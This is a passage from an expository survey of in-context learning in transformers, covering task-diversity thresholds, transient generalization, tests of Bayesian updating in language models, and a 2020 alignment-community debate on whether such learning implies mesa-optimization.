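All the new rules in these tests were linear, like the training rules. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, 2023) and Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, 2023) trained networks on mixtures of function families, then tested them on functions outside those families.

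On tasks from the pretraining mixture, both research teams found near-optimal behavior. Panwar and colleagues used two groups of ten-weight linear rules. The first weight was 3 in one group and −3 in the other, and the remaining weights were random. The network's errors and the weights implied by its answers matched those of the exact Bayesian predictor at nearly every prompt length. Like Lin and Lee's predictor, this one needs no separate step to recognize which group a rule belongs to.

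In another experiment, Panwar and colleagues trained networks on sums of waves. When the prompt had few demonstrations, the networks' predictions favored low frequencies if those had been more common in training, but not if all frequencies had been equally common. The bias toward simple functions therefore came from the training data, as expected if the training data determine the prior.

Panwar and colleagues tested networks on unseen families of functions built from ten inputs and their 55 products of two, such as x₁x₂ or x₃². Each family contained weighted sums of ten of these products, with the weights drawn at random. There are about 29 billion such families, and each network trained on between 10 and 5,000 of them. Networks trained on few families did badly on unseen ones. Networks trained on more came close to the accuracy of Lasso, a regression method that favors rules with few nonzero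 weights, applied to all 55 products. Their errors on seen and unseen families became almost equal, partly because errors on the seen ones rose. A Bayesian predictor that knew the list of training families would have kept its accuracy on the seen ones.

Yadlowsky and colleagues found much less generalization. They trained one network on straight lines and cosine waves of one variable, and it could continue either kind well from a few demonstrations. But when the demonstrations followed a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable only if one of the two dominated, and erratic if both contributed substantially. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of the billion training examples had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network handled frequencies that were uncommon in training but failed at the extremes.

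These findings conflict less than they seem to. With 100 training families, each of the 55 products appears in about 18 of them, always as part of a weighted sum, so an unseen family requires the same operation on a new selection of products. The network of Yadlowsky and colleagues was never trained on sums of a line and a wave. It might have learned to add them if its training data had contained many different combinations, but they did not test this. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. Its tasks lie in low-dimensional subspaces, and training on a sufficiently diverse set of them allows generalization to regions with zero probability in training.

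The failures are evidence against the idea that a transformer learns an all-purpose fitting procedure from whatever it trains on, but not against the idea that it learns a more limited one. A least-squares program that can only adjust the slope of a line also fails on waves, and a Bayesian predictor fails on functions that its prior gives zero probability.

### From memorizing tasks to learning them

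Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, used images instead of numerical functions. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled all the images with one random linear transformation and reassigned the ten labels. A transformer received labeled images from one task and had to label the next image.

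As the number of training tasks grew, its behavior went through three phases:

1. With few tasks, it memorized them all. It labeled images from a training task correctly from the start, so further demonstrations brought no improvement.
2. With more tasks, it improved over the course of a prompt, but only on training tasks. It was using the demonstrations to identify the task.
3. With at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks, and a large enough network, it also improved on tasks it had never seen.

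In the middle phase, accuracy thus rose with the number of demonstrations although the network could not do anything new.

Networks in the last phase could also classify images from other datasets. The table shows accuracy on the hundredth image after 99 labeled examples, where guessing gives 10 percent. The transformer and the LSTM had trained only on tasks made from MNIST. The gradient-descent column is for a network that updated its weights after every example.

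| Test images | Gradient descent | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70.3% | 25.4% | 73.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 50.8% | 28.1% | 62.2% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 37.9% | 18.1% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 14.8% | 12.1% | 19.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10.2% | 11.1% | 14.6% |

The transformer learned to classify images of clothing better than ordinary gradient descent did from 99 examples, without changing its weights. Its advantage on photographs and house numbers was small because neither method did much better than guessing.

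Kirsch and colleagues found that only larger networks generalized, while Raventós and colleagues found that larger networks needed more tasks to generalize. Both findings could be true, because a very small network may lack the capacity to run a learning algorithm, and a network well above that size may have room to memorize instead.

### Four competing algorithms

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, looked more closely at what networks do between these phases. They trained two-layer transformers on sets of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains with ten states, the kind of data that Gibson and colleagues later used. A network can predict the next state with any of four algorithms, which differ in two ways. It can use the frequencies of single states or of pairs, and it can use them either to find the best match among its stored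 chains or to estimate the probabilities directly from the prompt.

A chain with two states might produce the sequence A B A B A B. Single-state frequencies give a probability of one half that the next state is A. Pair frequencies give a higher probability, because A has followed B both times. With one imaginary observation added for each state, the estimate is (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.75. Park and colleagues point out that matching stored chains and estimating the probabilities directly are both forms of Bayesian inference, with different priors.

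Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the algorithms apart. First, they shuffled the prompt, which destroys the information in pairs but keeps single-state frequencies intact, so a network that relies on pairs should change its predictions. Second, to detect retrieval, they gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to a fresh set of random ones. The tests divided the networks into four regions, depending on the number of chains and the amount of training. A weighted mixture of the four algorithms reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly. They fitted the mixture's weights on training chains only, and the same weights then predicted how the network's error on new chains would rise and fall.

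At a certain point in training, networks trained on more than 64 chains did about equally well on old and new chains. When Park and colleagues made the network four times wider, it needed 1,024 chains, 16 times as many, before it used pair frequencies from the prompt. They think the wider network learned the retrieval algorithms faster, and that these then blocked the one that generalizes better. With only two states per chain, even 2,048 chains were not enough, because such chains are easy to memorize.

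### Generalization that appears and then fades

In several of these experiments, the network learned to handle new tasks and then lost the ability as training continued, a pattern called transient generalization. In one of Park and colleagues' runs, with 128 chains, the error on both old and new chains fell sharply after about 600 training steps. The error on new chains then began to rise again, while the error on old ones did not.

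Panwar and colleagues found the same in the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues. With 128 to 2,048 training rules, the network first matched ridge regression on new rules, then drifted toward the memorizing predictor and ended up between the two. With 4,096 rules or more, they saw no such drift by the end of training.

It is harder to establish whether networks trained on many tasks generalize permanently or would start memorizing if trained for longer than anyone has tried. Raventós and colleagues trained their small networks four times as long, and the threshold did not move. Gibson and colleagues measured how long networks generalized on Markov chains before they switched to memorizing, and found that this time grew roughly as 1 / (K₂ − K)², where K is the number of chains and K₂ is a critical number. Halving the distance to K₂ therefore makes the generalizing period four times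 as long. They hypothesize that above K₂ networks never switch to memorizing, because the part of the network that encodes which chain is in use can no longer distinguish the chains reliably.

### Trading loss against complexity

Training favors the memorizing predictor, so it is puzzling that networks ever learn the generalizing one, and that they often learn it first. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by applying Bayes' rule to the training process as well. In their weighted average of the two predictors, the weights express how strongly the network prefers each one. These preferences start out favoring the simpler predictor and shift toward the one that fits the training data better. The logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing is

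η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. The constants γ and α set how fast evidence from training accumulates. The exponent on N is below 1 because neural networks typically learn more slowly as training goes on. To measure complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the program and data that each predictor needs, took the smallest file size, and raised it to a fitted power β. The memorizing predictor must store the list of tasks, so its file grows with the list, while the generalizing predictor's does not.

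Suppose α is 0.5, so evidence grows with the square root of N. With a short list of tasks, let γΔL be 0.02 and ΔK be 4. With a longer list, memorizing is more complex and also less useful, because the two predictors become more alike, so let γΔL be 0.01 and ΔK be 8.

| Training steps | Weight on memorizing, short list | Weight on memorizing, long list |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| 40,000 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
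| 160,000 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 640,000 | above 0.99 | 0.50 |

With both lists, the network first generalizes and later memorizes, but the change takes 16 times as many steps with the long list. If training stopped after 160,000 steps, generalization would be transient with the short list but seem permanent with the long one. The task-diversity threshold and transient generalization would then both result from the same trade-off.

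Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to transformers from 11 training runs in each setting and compared the formula's predictions with the networks' outputs, including outputs from conditions they had not used for fitting. They repeated this for 72 combinations of setting, network width, prompt length and number of dimensions. On average, the formula explained 97 percent of the variance in regression outputs and agreed with 92 percent of classifications. In the urn setting, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the network's probabilities.

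These figures are impressive for a formula with three constants, but a single predictor already describes the network well over much of the range, so a formula can score highly just by putting the switch in the right place. The timing of the switch is a harder test. The formula implies that the time until memorization takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. The networks behaved this way, although the last two measured switches departed from the predicted curve. Wider networks memorized more, and the fitted β fell as width increased, consistent with a weaker penalty on complexity.

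In the urn experiments, networks trained on many tasks also drifted slowly toward memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues cite this against Raventós and colleagues' claim that such networks only move closer to the generalizing predictor. But the disagreement may matter little in practice. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the time to the switch to memorizing approaches infinity as the two predictors become alike, and no finite experiment can distinguish an extremely slow drift from none.

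Wurgaft and colleagues also argue that, instead of calling in-context learning "non-Bayesian", one should ask under which assumptions it is Bayesian, because a learner that favors simplicity can rationally prefer the generalizing predictor. This makes the Bayesian view more flexible but also harder to refute. If any departure from the training tasks can count as a preference for simplicity, the view can be tested only when someone specifies that preference in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues do so in part, since they measure complexity with standard compression programs, but they fit the strength of the preference to the networks. They also assume that file size is linked to difficulty for a transformer, which they call a crucial limitation.

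Wurgaft and colleagues' formula also uses the same weights on the two predictors for every prompt, set by training. A fully Bayesian mixture would also update these weights using the demonstrations in the prompt, giving more weight to the generalizing predictor when they fit none of the stored tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to prompts from the training tasks, where this matters less, and list new tasks as a next step.

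### A theory without fitted constants

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the timing from the data alone. Their setting is equivalent to the urn problem. There are D topics, each a fixed list of probabilities for K possible tokens, and each of N training documents consists of T tokens drawn from one topic. The generalizing predictor counts tokens and, after t of them, gives a token that has appeared c times the probability (c + 1) / (t + K). The memorizing predictor has to store the probabilities for every topic, about D × K numbers.

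For a learner that makes the best possible use of the training documents, the loss that remains from not yet knowing the topics is approximately

DK / (2NT)

With 512 topics, 32 tokens and documents of length 128, a network has to learn about 16,400 numbers to know the topics, as many as there are tokens in 128 documents. Ten times as many documents reduce the remaining loss to 0.05 nats. Doubling the number of topics doubles the number of documents needed to reach the same loss. The counting rule belongs to a family with only K² parameters, about 1,000 here, and the amount of data needed to learn it does not depend on the number of topics. If there are many topics, a network can therefore learn to count long before it can learn the topics.

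Trained transformers followed these predictions closely. With 32 topics and 64 tokens, a one-layer network matched the memorizing predictor on the topics it was trained on, but on new topics it did worse than assigning every token equal probability. With 8,192 topics, it followed the counting rule on both training and new topics. Cagnetta and Christensen call the framework of Wurgaft and colleagues phenomenological because it assumes a learning curve and a preference for simplicity that their own theory either derives or does not need. But their theory has so far covered only one of the three settings.

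Data requirements alone can't explain the regression results. At 32,768 rules, the main network of Raventós and colleagues had seen each rule in about 3,900 sequences, or nearly 8,000 demonstrations for every unknown weight. An ideal learner should have known all the rules by then, yet the network was still moving toward ridge regression. Cagnetta and Christensen argue that a network must specialize eventually if it is expressive enough and training finds the optimum. Presumably the regression networks failed to meet one of these conditions, possibly because of a limit on storage like the one Gibson and colleagues propose.

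Other theoretical work from 2026 finds the same general effect of diversity, but the effect looks less like a universal threshold. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rises during training when there are 10 training tasks and falls steadily when there are 100, but this change is not a phase transition in the strict physical sense. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner with fixed features to one that learns its features. More diverse tasks narrow the gap between old and new tasks for both, but the learner with fixed features becomes less accurate on the old tasks, while the other mainly improves on the new ones.

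### Why language models are hard to test in this way

None of these thresholds carries over to a language model. They range from 64 Markov chains to more than 16,000 regression rules, and they depend on the size of the network, the complexity of the tasks and the length of training. The synthetic tasks were also about equally common in training, while some tasks in web text must be millions of times more common than others. A language model might memorize the common tasks and use a more general method for the rest.

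Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks and measure their diversity. They are still encouraged that a moderate number of tasks was enough for regression, because it suggests that language models may be able to solve many tasks that differ considerably from their training text. Yadlowsky and colleagues add that nobody knows what a family of tasks, or a combination of two families, would be in natural language. They tried to bring their setup slightly closer to language by turning their numbers into tokens, but could not get the network's training loss to fall significantly.

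Overlap between tests and training text is another obstacle. To avoid it, *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) proposes training transformers on a collection of smaller datasets from known domains. Researchers can then guarantee that a test task is new, but the network is no longer a language model trained on web text.

With existing language models, researchers have mostly made one part of a task new and left the rest familiar. Arbitrary labels attach new names to old categories, private messages come from unknown people who write in a known language, and the altered addition problems for GPT-4 changed a familiar sum by one. Researchers could easily go further by drawing a random mapping after a model's training has ended, so that the model cannot have stored it. Success would rule out retrieval of that particular mapping, but the model could still be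 using more general knowledge from training. The regression networks, for example, handled new linear rules, but their training had taught them about linear rules in general. To find out how far beyond its training a language model can go, researchers would need something like the two reference predictors of Raventós and colleagues, and nobody can compute either for web text.

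## Whether language models update as Bayes' rule requires

Some consequences of Bayes' rule hold for any prior, so researchers can test whether a language model's predictions satisfy them without knowing which tasks its training text contained.

### Interchangeable examples and the martingale property

Examples are exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable, as with flips of the same coin or independent demonstrations of the same task. A Bayesian predictor that assumes exchangeability must make the same prediction whatever order the examples come in. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a predictor that treats an endless sequence as exchangeable makes the same predictions as one that updates a prior over latent tasks by Bayes' rule.

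Suppose a coin has landed heads in 3 of 4 flips, and every bias was equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule gives a chance of heads of (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 4/6. Another head would raise this to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. Weighting these two by how likely they are now gives

4/6 × 5/7 + 2/6 × 4/7 = 28/42 = 4/6

If a model follows Bayes' rule, its expected prediction after an imagined coin flip equals its current prediction. This is the martingale property, and it holds because imagining a flip adds no information about the coin.

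A predictor that exaggerates the evidence lacks this property. Suppose it squares the Bayesian odds, so that 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1 and heads gets a probability of 0.80. The probability of heads would then be 0.86 after another head and 0.64 after a tail. Weighted by the predictor's current probabilities for the next flip, these average 0.82, which is higher than the current 0.80.

A predictor can have the martingale property, meaning that its expected next prediction always equals its present one, and still depend on the order of the examples. For instance, a predictor that starts at 0.5 and moves halfway toward each result (1 for heads, 0 for tails) has this property, but it ends at 0.47 after three heads and then a tail, and at 0.91 if the tail comes first. So satisfying the martingale property does not show that a model makes exact Bayesian predictions for interchangeable examples, although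 violating it shows that the model does not.

### Letting language models continue the data

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models coin flips, numbers from a normal distribution, or short records of whether patients had a fever and a disease. The prompt stated that the data were independent and came from the same distribution. Each model then generated more data of the same kind, up to 200 times per setting.

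Falck and colleagues checked two consequences of the martingale property. On average, the first and second halves of a continuation should have the same mean. Neighboring flips should be no more strongly related than flips further apart, because a Bayesian predictor connects them only through the coin's unknown bias. For comparison, they sampled continuations from an exact Bayesian model and calculated how far chance alone would move each measure.

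Given 50 coin flips, most models passed the test when they generated 25 more. GPT-4 was the main exception, failing for coins with a 0.3 and a 0.5 chance of heads. Failures became more frequent when the models generated 100 flips. When the continuations were ten times as long as the data, Llama-2 and Mistral generated a steadily increasing share of ones. Falck and colleagues call such changes "introspective hallucinations" because a model's own output changes its forecast.

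The models did worse with numbers. When the true mean was −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property, even in short continuations. GPT-3.5 generated numbers that varied too little. Their variance was 0.71, but it should have been slightly higher than the data's variance of 1 because of uncertainty about the mean. On the patient records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both fell outside the Bayesian range.

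A further test gauged each model's uncertainty from the spread of its estimates of the coin's bias, with each continuation implying one estimate. For a Bayesian predictor, this spread should roughly halve when the data quadruple, provided the continuations grow in proportion. It shrank more slowly for Llama-2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few flips. A strong prior near the true bias could explain the overconfidence, but such a prior would also have kept the spread small after many flips. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian pattern but did not match it exactly.

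### What the violations rule out

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Their evidence against exact Bayesian inference is strong for data whose order doesn't matter, but it does not rule out approximate Bayesian inference, because small errors can accumulate. A model with a 1 percent chance of making an error at each coin flip would make at least one in about 63 percent of 100-flip continuations. Falck and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers.

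Training after pretraining may also contribute to the problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models in the comparison, generally did worst. After Falck and colleagues finetuned the smallest GPT-3 on thousands of similar sequences, it followed the martingale property more closely but still failed some checks.

A defender of the Bayesian view can reply that order usually matters in text. A Bayesian predictor trained on text might assign some probability to a coin's bias changing during the sequence, even if the prompt states that the bias is fixed. It would then not treat the flips as interchangeable, so neither requirement would apply. Xie and colleagues' theory also allows the order of demonstrations to matter, although Falck and colleagues point out that its proof relies on a close approximation that treats the demonstrations as independent.

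This reply defends the Bayesian view by making it much weaker. A language model assigns a probability to every text, and its predictions always formally match that distribution conditioned on the prompt. If the prior may include any dependence on order, calling the model Bayesian doesn't rule out any pattern of predictions.

### Bayesian on average over orderings

Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, attribute the violations to positional encodings, which give a transformer each token's position. They originally argued that transformers approach the best possible predictions when averaged over orderings, though not in each ordering. In a revised version, they concede that dependence on order rules out exact equivalence with a posterior, but maintain that a model can still predict nearly as well as a Bayesian one, as measured by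 log loss.

For interchangeable examples, their argument divides the loss into two parts:

average excess loss = KL divergence of the averaged prediction from the Bayesian one + cost of using a single order

Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.57 when the examples come in one order and 0.77 when they come in another. The average, 0.67, matches the Bayesian answer in the coin example. The disagreement of 20 percentage points between orderings adds only about 0.03 bits per flip to the unavoidable log loss of 0.92 bits.

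Chlon and colleagues found that the averaged predictions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, were close to a Bayesian reference. On two-symbol sequences, the difference was 0.011 bits after 4 examples and 0.002 bits after 256. With four symbols, the differences were 0.116 and 0.005 bits. The order of the demonstrations had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Across 16 random orders of eight demonstrations, the standard deviation of the correct answer's probability was about 1.6 percentage points, and averaging the predictions lowered the loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212.

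They also changed the position signals in Qwen while keeping its weights fixed. Restarting the position count at the start of each demonstration reduced the variance between orderings by a factor of 21 and raised the loss on a Bayesian prediction task by 0.02. On a task where the first example had a special role, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66, so a model cannot simply discard position information.

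In small transformers trained from scratch, removing positional encodings eliminated the dependence on order. But these networks combined all positions symmetrically at the end, so the result follows from their design. In a model like GPT-3, where each token receives information only from earlier ones, order can affect predictions even without positional encodings.

### The cost of the concession

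Averaging predictions over every order of the demonstrations makes any predictor independent of order, even one that isn't Bayesian. In the earlier regression example, taking one gradient step on each of two demonstrations gave w = 0.64 in one order and 0.76 in the other. The average is 0.70, but the posterior mean is 1.33. Evidence that a model is Bayesian must therefore come from how close its averaged prediction is to an exact posterior predictive, which researchers can calculate only for simple tasks.

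Averaging does not fully answer Falck and colleagues either. They shuffled the given data before generating each continuation, so the drift they measured was already an average over orderings of those data. (The generated examples always came last, so they did not average over every ordering of the whole sequence.)

A model normally sees its demonstrations in a single order, so if it is Bayesian only on average, the theory no longer determines how much a particular demonstration should change its answer. The model's uncertainty is also harder to interpret. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial that has reached 50 of its 100 patients. The company wants to know how much of its uncertainty is about the drug, which the remaining 50 patients could reduce, and how much is ordinary variation between patients. It can separate the two if the model has a coherent posterior, but not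 if the model's forecast drifts as it generates patients.

The comparison with rival predictors is also less decisive than it appears. After four examples with four possible symbols, Qwen's averaged predictions were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian reference than to the observed frequencies. But observed frequencies give zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared, so they are a weak rival even with the small correction that Chlon and colleagues applied. When the rival added one to every count, the differences were at most about 0.02 bits from four examples on and did not consistently favour either predictor. Bayes' rule with a uniform prior also prescribes adding one, so this comparison cannot distinguish a posterior from a simple counting rule.

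Their interventions do show that Qwen uses a running count or something closely related. On two-symbol sequences, copying a small part of the activations from a prompt with different counts restored 88 percent of the difference in prediction. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. But as with Feder and Urbanke's coins, a model can use the counts without computing a posterior.

If a model's predictions depend on the order of the demonstrations, that counts equally against exact Bayesian inference on interchangeable demonstrations and exact optimization over all of them at once, so order effects alone cannot favor either view. Shen and colleagues' argument is directed at the optimization view.

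### A Bayesian law for the learning curve

Even an approximately Bayesian model should improve with more demonstrations in a characteristic way. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for this curve. Let A be the probability that the right task gives to a typical demonstration, B the probability that the alternatives give to it, and ρ the prior of the right task. After n demonstrations, the expected probability of the next correct example is

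[ρAᴷⁿ⁺¹ + (1 − ρ)Bᴷⁿ⁺¹] / [ρAᴷⁿ + (1 − ρ)Bᴷⁿ]

With K = 1, this is the posterior predictive for a prompt in which every demonstration is equally informative. If A is 0.9, B is 0.3 and ρ is 0.1, the probability rises from 0.36 without demonstrations to 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.84 after one, two, three and four demonstrations. Researchers fit K to the data. With K = 0.5, four demonstrations would count as two, giving a probability of 0.60.

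Arora and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on GINC, the synthetic dataset of Xie and colleagues, and compared the formula with three others, which contain the fitted constants C, α, c and n₀. Every error in the table is a fraction of the average probability. For the extrapolation test, they fitted each formula to the first 5 percent of a curve and used it to predict the rest.

| Formula | Shape | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error in extrapolation |
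|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Cn^(−α) + c | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Bounded power law | C(1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + c | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Logistic | C / (1 + (n/n₀)^(−α)) + c | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bayesian | as above | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |

All four formulas fit complete curves about equally well, with the Bayesian one slightly the worst, so a good fit to a complete curve is very weak evidence for Bayesian inference. The extrapolation result is more informative, because the Bayesian formula predicted the unseen part best without having many more constants. For five tasks, it has 16, compared with 15 for the power law and 20 for each of the other two.

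The fitted constants also made some sense. GINC's five sources were equally common in training, and the fitted priors were roughly equal, though noisy. K generally rose with the length of the demonstrations, as it should if longer demonstrations carry more evidence. A stricter test would vary how common each source was in training and check whether the fitted priors changed to match.

K also allows the formula to depart from Bayes' rule. Arora and colleagues introduced it because a demonstration may contain several tokens and so provide more or less than one unit of evidence. But if A and B already describe a whole demonstration, a K other than 1 means that the model gives the evidence too much or too little weight. The curve alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

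Arora and colleagues report that the formula makes accurate predictions for language models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that tuning had lowered the prior probability of harmful behavior without making the behavior harder to learn from demonstrations. This conclusion requires the fitted constants to measure a prior and a likelihood separately, which is a stronger claim than that the formula fits the curve.

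### Demonstrations and steering as one belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether a second way of influencing a model fits the same account. Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. To make the vector, they averaged activations on examples of a behavior and subtracted the average on contrasting examples. They propose that demonstrations supply evidence for a concept, whereas steering changes its prior. The log odds of the behavior are then

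log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the strength of steering, N is the number of demonstrations, b reflects the original prior, and a, γ and α are further fitted constants. The table uses invented values: a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5.

| Demonstrations | Probability without steering | Probability with steering of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
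| 64 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

With steering, the behavior becomes more likely than not at 16 demonstrations instead of 36. The same amount of steering in the opposite direction would raise this threshold to 64. A modest change in the number of demonstrations or the amount of steering can change the model's usual answer near the threshold, but may have little visible effect farther away.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 demonstrations. The demonstrations came from five sets of yes-or-no questions and gave the answers of a particular persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. The predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 for steering strengths left out of the fitting. The correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. They found similar results when the demonstrations gave sentiment labels new meanings.

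If steering acts on a prior, it should shift the log odds by the same amount at every number of demonstrations. If it instead changed how much the model learned from each demonstration, the curves would differ in steepness. The results support a constant shift, but they do not show that steering acts on a prior, because any other constant added to the log odds would have the same effect. The correlations are also high partly because the curves rise smoothly from near 0 to near 1, and a flexible formula can predict intermediate steering strengths well on such curves.

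The exponent 1 − α raises a problem for the Bayesian interpretation. If demonstrations are independent given the concept, the evidence they provide should grow in proportion to N. In the fitted model it grows more slowly. With α = 0.5, four times as many demonstrations provide only twice as much evidence. Bigelow and colleagues added this discount because earlier work had found power-law learning curves. A Bayesian predictor could discount evidence this way if it treated the demonstrations as repeating one another, but the discount in the formula is not derived from such an assumption.

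Bigelow and colleagues note that their model describes averages better than individual answers. They considered only two competing concepts at a time. Steering worked only in one or a few layers and within a limited range of strengths, and it had no clear effect on one language model they tried, phi-4-mini-instruct.

These curve fits support the idea that the effects of demonstrations and steering add together in a single quantity that controls the answer. To test whether that quantity is a posterior over latent tasks, researchers would need to measure the prior and the evidence in each demonstration independently of the fits. Otherwise, a fitted constant could hide an error in the model's updating.

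### Sampling a transformer's implied beliefs

In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) found a way to recover a prior and a posterior from only the sequences that a transformer generates, without fitting a learning curve. A Bayes-filtered transformer is one trained on sequences that each come from a latent task drawn from a known prior. The prior-data fitted networks described earlier are examples.

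The method can distinguish between beliefs that give the same next prediction. A predictor that is certain a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2, and so does one that considers every bias equally likely. But the first gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4, while the second gives them 1/3, because after one head it assigns a higher probability to another. The difference becomes obvious in long generated sequences, where the first predictor produces about half heads every time and the second produces mostly heads in some and mostly tails in others.

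Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on coin flips, with a uniform prior over the coin's bias. They then had it generate many long sequences and recorded the share of ones in each. The distribution of these shares approximates the transformer's implied prior when the prompt is empty and its implied posterior when the prompt contains flips. The recovered prior was close to uniform. After a prompt with 5 ones in 32 flips, the recovered distribution was close to the exact posterior, which has a mean of 0.18.

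This is better evidence of Bayesian updating than a match between average predictions, because the shape of the whole distribution has to be right both before and after the prompt. Aswadi and colleagues also applied the method to urns, linear regression and Markov chains. The task-diversity threshold and transient generalization appeared in the recovered beliefs too, so neither finding depends on comparing predictions alone. Because the method uses only outputs, it cannot show that any activation represents the posterior.

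It also requires the generated examples to be interchangeable, or to meet a similar condition for Markov chains. A language model's long continuations may reflect the drift that Falck and colleagues found as well as any initial uncertainty. Short continuations reduce the drift but add noise. After 50 flips of a fair coin, the exact posterior for the coin's bias typically has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The share of heads in 25 generated flips would have a standard deviation of 0.10 even if the model gave heads a probability of exactly 0.5 on every flip.

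## Whether inference or retrieval rules out mesa-optimization

A language model that infers a latent task or retrieves a stored skill might seem not to be running an optimizer as well. AI safety researchers debated an early version of this question online in 2020, the year GPT-3 appeared.

### Agents that kept learning with fixed weights

The debate began with agents that Matt Botvinick's group at DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights so that it earns more reward. One task was to choose between slot machines, with new and unknown payout rates in every episode. The agents had a memory of their past choices and rewards, and they kept improving after the researchers froze their weights. Botvinick described this as a second learning algorithm emerging from the first. Some participants took this as evidence that mesa-optimizers would be common.

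Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, disagreed. A player who doesn't know which machine pays best has to try several and then stick with the best, so any good policy for this task must respond to past results. Shah compared this to an agent watching the ball in the video game Pong. He accepted that one could say the agents had learned a learning algorithm, but he considered the experiments "~zero evidence" that their weights encoded a search.

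Hubinger agreed that the experiments gave no evidence about the agents' internal structure, and so none about mesa-optimization. But he still thought that predicting text requires a model to learn "in a pretty meaningful way", because it must work out from the prompt what the writer is trying to do. Another participant agreed but pointed out that a model could learn in that sense without containing a second reinforcement-learning algorithm.

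Nevan Wichers suggested that the agents might follow a very simple heuristic, such as choosing at random 10 percent of the time and otherwise choosing whatever had earned the most in the last ten steps. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that researchers in the field usually thought such agents performed amortized Bayesian inference. In their view, the agent's memory tracks the sufficient statistics of the task, a summary of past observations that contains everything a Bayesian would need. For slot machines, these are the wins and losses on each machine. A fairly simple rule can turn them into a choice, so the agent can learn from experience without search.

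Branwen cited Ortega and colleagues, who had extended their analysis from prediction to decisions, using small examples of two kinds of agent. One kind was Bayes-optimal, and the other used Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acting as if it were true.

### When a good model becomes a learner

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, asked why people saw mesa-optimization in these agents but hardly discussed it for GPT-3, which also improves with frozen weights. GPT-3 has no memory that lasts from one token to the next, but it can reconstruct what it has learned by reprocessing the whole prompt. Demski used the example of weather to show how an ordinary predictive model can gradually come to resemble a learning algorithm.

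In his simplest world, most days are sunny and rain always lasts two days. A system that learns to predict this weather has learned a fact, and nobody would say it learns anything new on the first rainy day. In the next world, the probability of rain might be 0.1 after a sunny day and 0.7 after a rainy one. A single rainy day then raises the forecast to 0.7, which looks like learning from one example.

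In a third world, the probability of another rainy day after r in a row is r / (r + 1), so rain becomes more likely the longer it has lasted. The forecast is 0.50 after one rainy day, 0.75 after three and 0.90 after nine. The system might have memorized this formula as a fact about the climate. But Bayes' rule also gives this formula if each rainy spell has its own fixed daily chance of continuing, with every value equally likely beforehand. We could therefore describe a system that makes these forecasts as either recalling one fact or learning how persistent the current spell is.

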